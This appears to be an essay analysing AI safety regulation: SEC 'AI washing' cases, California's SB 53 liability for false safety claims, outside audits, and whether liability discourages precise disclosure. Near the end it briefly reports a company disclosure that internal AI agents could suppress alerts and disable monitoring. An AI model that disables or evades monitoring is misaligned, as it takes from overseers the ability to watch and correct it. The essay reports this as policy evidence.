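American regulators have punished companies for describing unbuilt AI as finished. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers over "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

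Delphia's case is a much clearer example of overstated completion than anything alleged against OpenAI. The SEC found that between 2019 and 2023 the firm claimed to use its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, when it had no such system. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim in some of its advertising. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

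The SEC has two advantages over anyone checking a claim about AI safety. Its examiners can inspect an adviser's records without waiting for a scandal, and such an inspection led Delphia to admit the truth. Its advertising rule also bars advisers from stating a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it when the SEC asks.

A similar rule for AI companies would require them to have evidence for a claim such as "we monitor access to our weights" before making it. Under SB 53, the attorney general must show that the claim is false or misleading. A company could show its evidence to the regulator in confidence, so the rule wouldn't help anyone trying to steal the weights. Companies would still often make public claims without publishing the evidence, but readers would have some reason to think it existed.

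The comparison is limited because "our safeguards are adequate" is mostly a judgement, whereas whether a firm feeds client data into a program is a simple question of fact. Both advisers were also small, and a $225,000 penalty would be negligible for a leading AI company. The SEC's approach would work best for claims with a date and a scope, such as a claim that filters ran on all traffic during a given month.

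### Whether the law requires an outside audit

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor, and a developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could apparently satisfy the reporting rule by saying so.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, doesn't require outside audits either, but it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. Larger fines give companies more reason to be careful, but they don't help the state discover false claims.

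The Carnegie report explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their own technology, and on government bodies to verify what they say. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this approach can produce the evidence legislators need to write better laws later. They also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

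The suit against OpenAI supports their second point. If Bonta's account is right, the public had heard of 27 incidents, and the figure of more than 80 emerged only when state investigators asked for it. The complaint also suggests that legal powers don't guarantee quick answers. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and said information was still missing when he sued 47 days later.

Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives companies' risk summaries under SB 53. That is a reason to read the report's praise of the law with some caution. Its call for stronger verification is more credible, because such a change would bring the companies more scrutiny.

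Outside audits have come first through a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.

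The auditors will therefore be in place a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. An accountant would normally want suitable criteria before accepting such work. This sequence is defensible if the companies use January to agree on access, confidentiality and payment, which can easily take that long. It would be a mistake for an auditor to use that month to approve a company's controls against criteria the company wrote itself.

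The deadline also makes it easy for companies to overstate their progress without saying anything false. On 1 January, a company could truthfully announce that it had hired an independent auditor, and many readers would take this to mean that an audit had already taken place. A more careful announcement would name the auditor and say which systems it will examine, which criteria it will use, and when it will report. Although the accord is voluntary, a materially misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53.

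### Whether liability makes companies say less

A law against false statements gives companies a reason to make fewer statements that anyone could prove false. Suppose a company publishes 30 specific claims about its safety measures and each has a 95% chance of being accurate. The chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A competitor that writes only "we take security seriously" runs almost no such risk. The company's lawyers will notice the difference, and the easiest way to reduce the risk is to delete claims. The public would lose about 28 accurate statements to avoid one or two errors.

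The good-faith exception weakens this incentive considerably. If it covers nine in ten of the errors, each claim has a 0.5% chance of being both wrong and illegal, and the chance of at least one illegal statement among the 30 falls to about 14%. Companies can lower that chance further by checking claims before publishing them, which the law is meant to encourage. The figures are invented, and real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why removing the exception could do more harm than good.

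SB 53 also makes complete silence illegal for large developers, since they must cover all ten subjects and report on each new model. But it doesn't stop them from being vague. A company must describe how it protects its weights, but may be able to leave out time limits, percentages and lists of systems. The company that promised to remove access within 24 hours broke its framework nine times. If it had promised to remove access "promptly", the state would have to argue about what "promptly" means.

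xAI replaced its two numerical limits with a test of "acceptable" risk in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. That is the change one would expect if liability discouraged precise promises. It proves little, however, because xAI appears to have rewritten the policy partly to suit European rules, and one company can't establish a trend. A better test would compare many companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 and count the promises that an outsider could check.

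OpenAI's experience may discourage disclosure more directly. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint against the company cites its own reports: an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyer might conclude that it's safer not to study such problems, or at least not to publish the results. But a company that stays silent about a known danger can face much worse consequences if the danger causes harm.

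Legislators can reduce the problem without giving up liability. They could treat an error more leniently if the company finds and corrects it quickly, much as American regulators give a trial sponsor 30 days to supply missing results before issuing a formal notice. They could also require specific figures, such as the number of departing staff who kept access too long, so that a company couldn't protect itself by leaving them out. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. Until it does, a company with a vague framework runs less legal risk than one that almost always follows a precise framework.
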